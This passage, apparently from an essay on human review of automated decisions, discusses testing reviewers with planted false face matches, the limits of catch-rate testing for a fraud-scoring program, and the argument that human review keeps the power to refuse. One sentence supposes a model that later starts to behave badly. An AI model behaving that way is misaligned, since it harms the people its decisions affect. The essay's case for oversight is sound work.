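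Suppose a regulator wants reviewers of face matches to reject at least 80% of false ones. The operator could mix 100 known false matches into the reviewers' ordinary work, much as the office planted wrong emails to test its clerk. If the reviewers reject 90, the regulator can be reasonably confident that their true rejection rate is above 80%. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would clearly fail, and the operator would have to redesign the review or give up the system. The test would also help with Elish's objection, because a company that had seen its reviewers fail could hardly blame one of them later for missing an error.

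Testing can't resolve Green's second objection. Even if caseworkers caught 90% of the fraud program's mistakes, it could still be wrong to put thousands of honest people under suspicion to find a few cheats. Someone has to decide that before the system goes into use.

Another reply is that a duty to review preserves the power to refuse. A company that drops review usually also reassigns the reviewers and removes the software that holds an action until someone approves it. If the model later starts to behave badly, or the company's managers order something indefensible, nobody can refuse. A caseworker who rarely disagrees with the fraud score can still refuse to cut off a family's income the week before a hearing. The program's designers may never have considered such a case, and a catch rate measured on ordinary errors doesn't count such refusals.

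This argument is strongest for slow, serious decisions about individual people, where one refusal can matter a great deal. It does little to justify asking a programmer to approve every command. Reviewers must also be free to refuse in practice. A caseworker who expects a reprimand for falling behind will rarely refuse, so an inspector should ask how often staff have refused and what happened to them afterwards.
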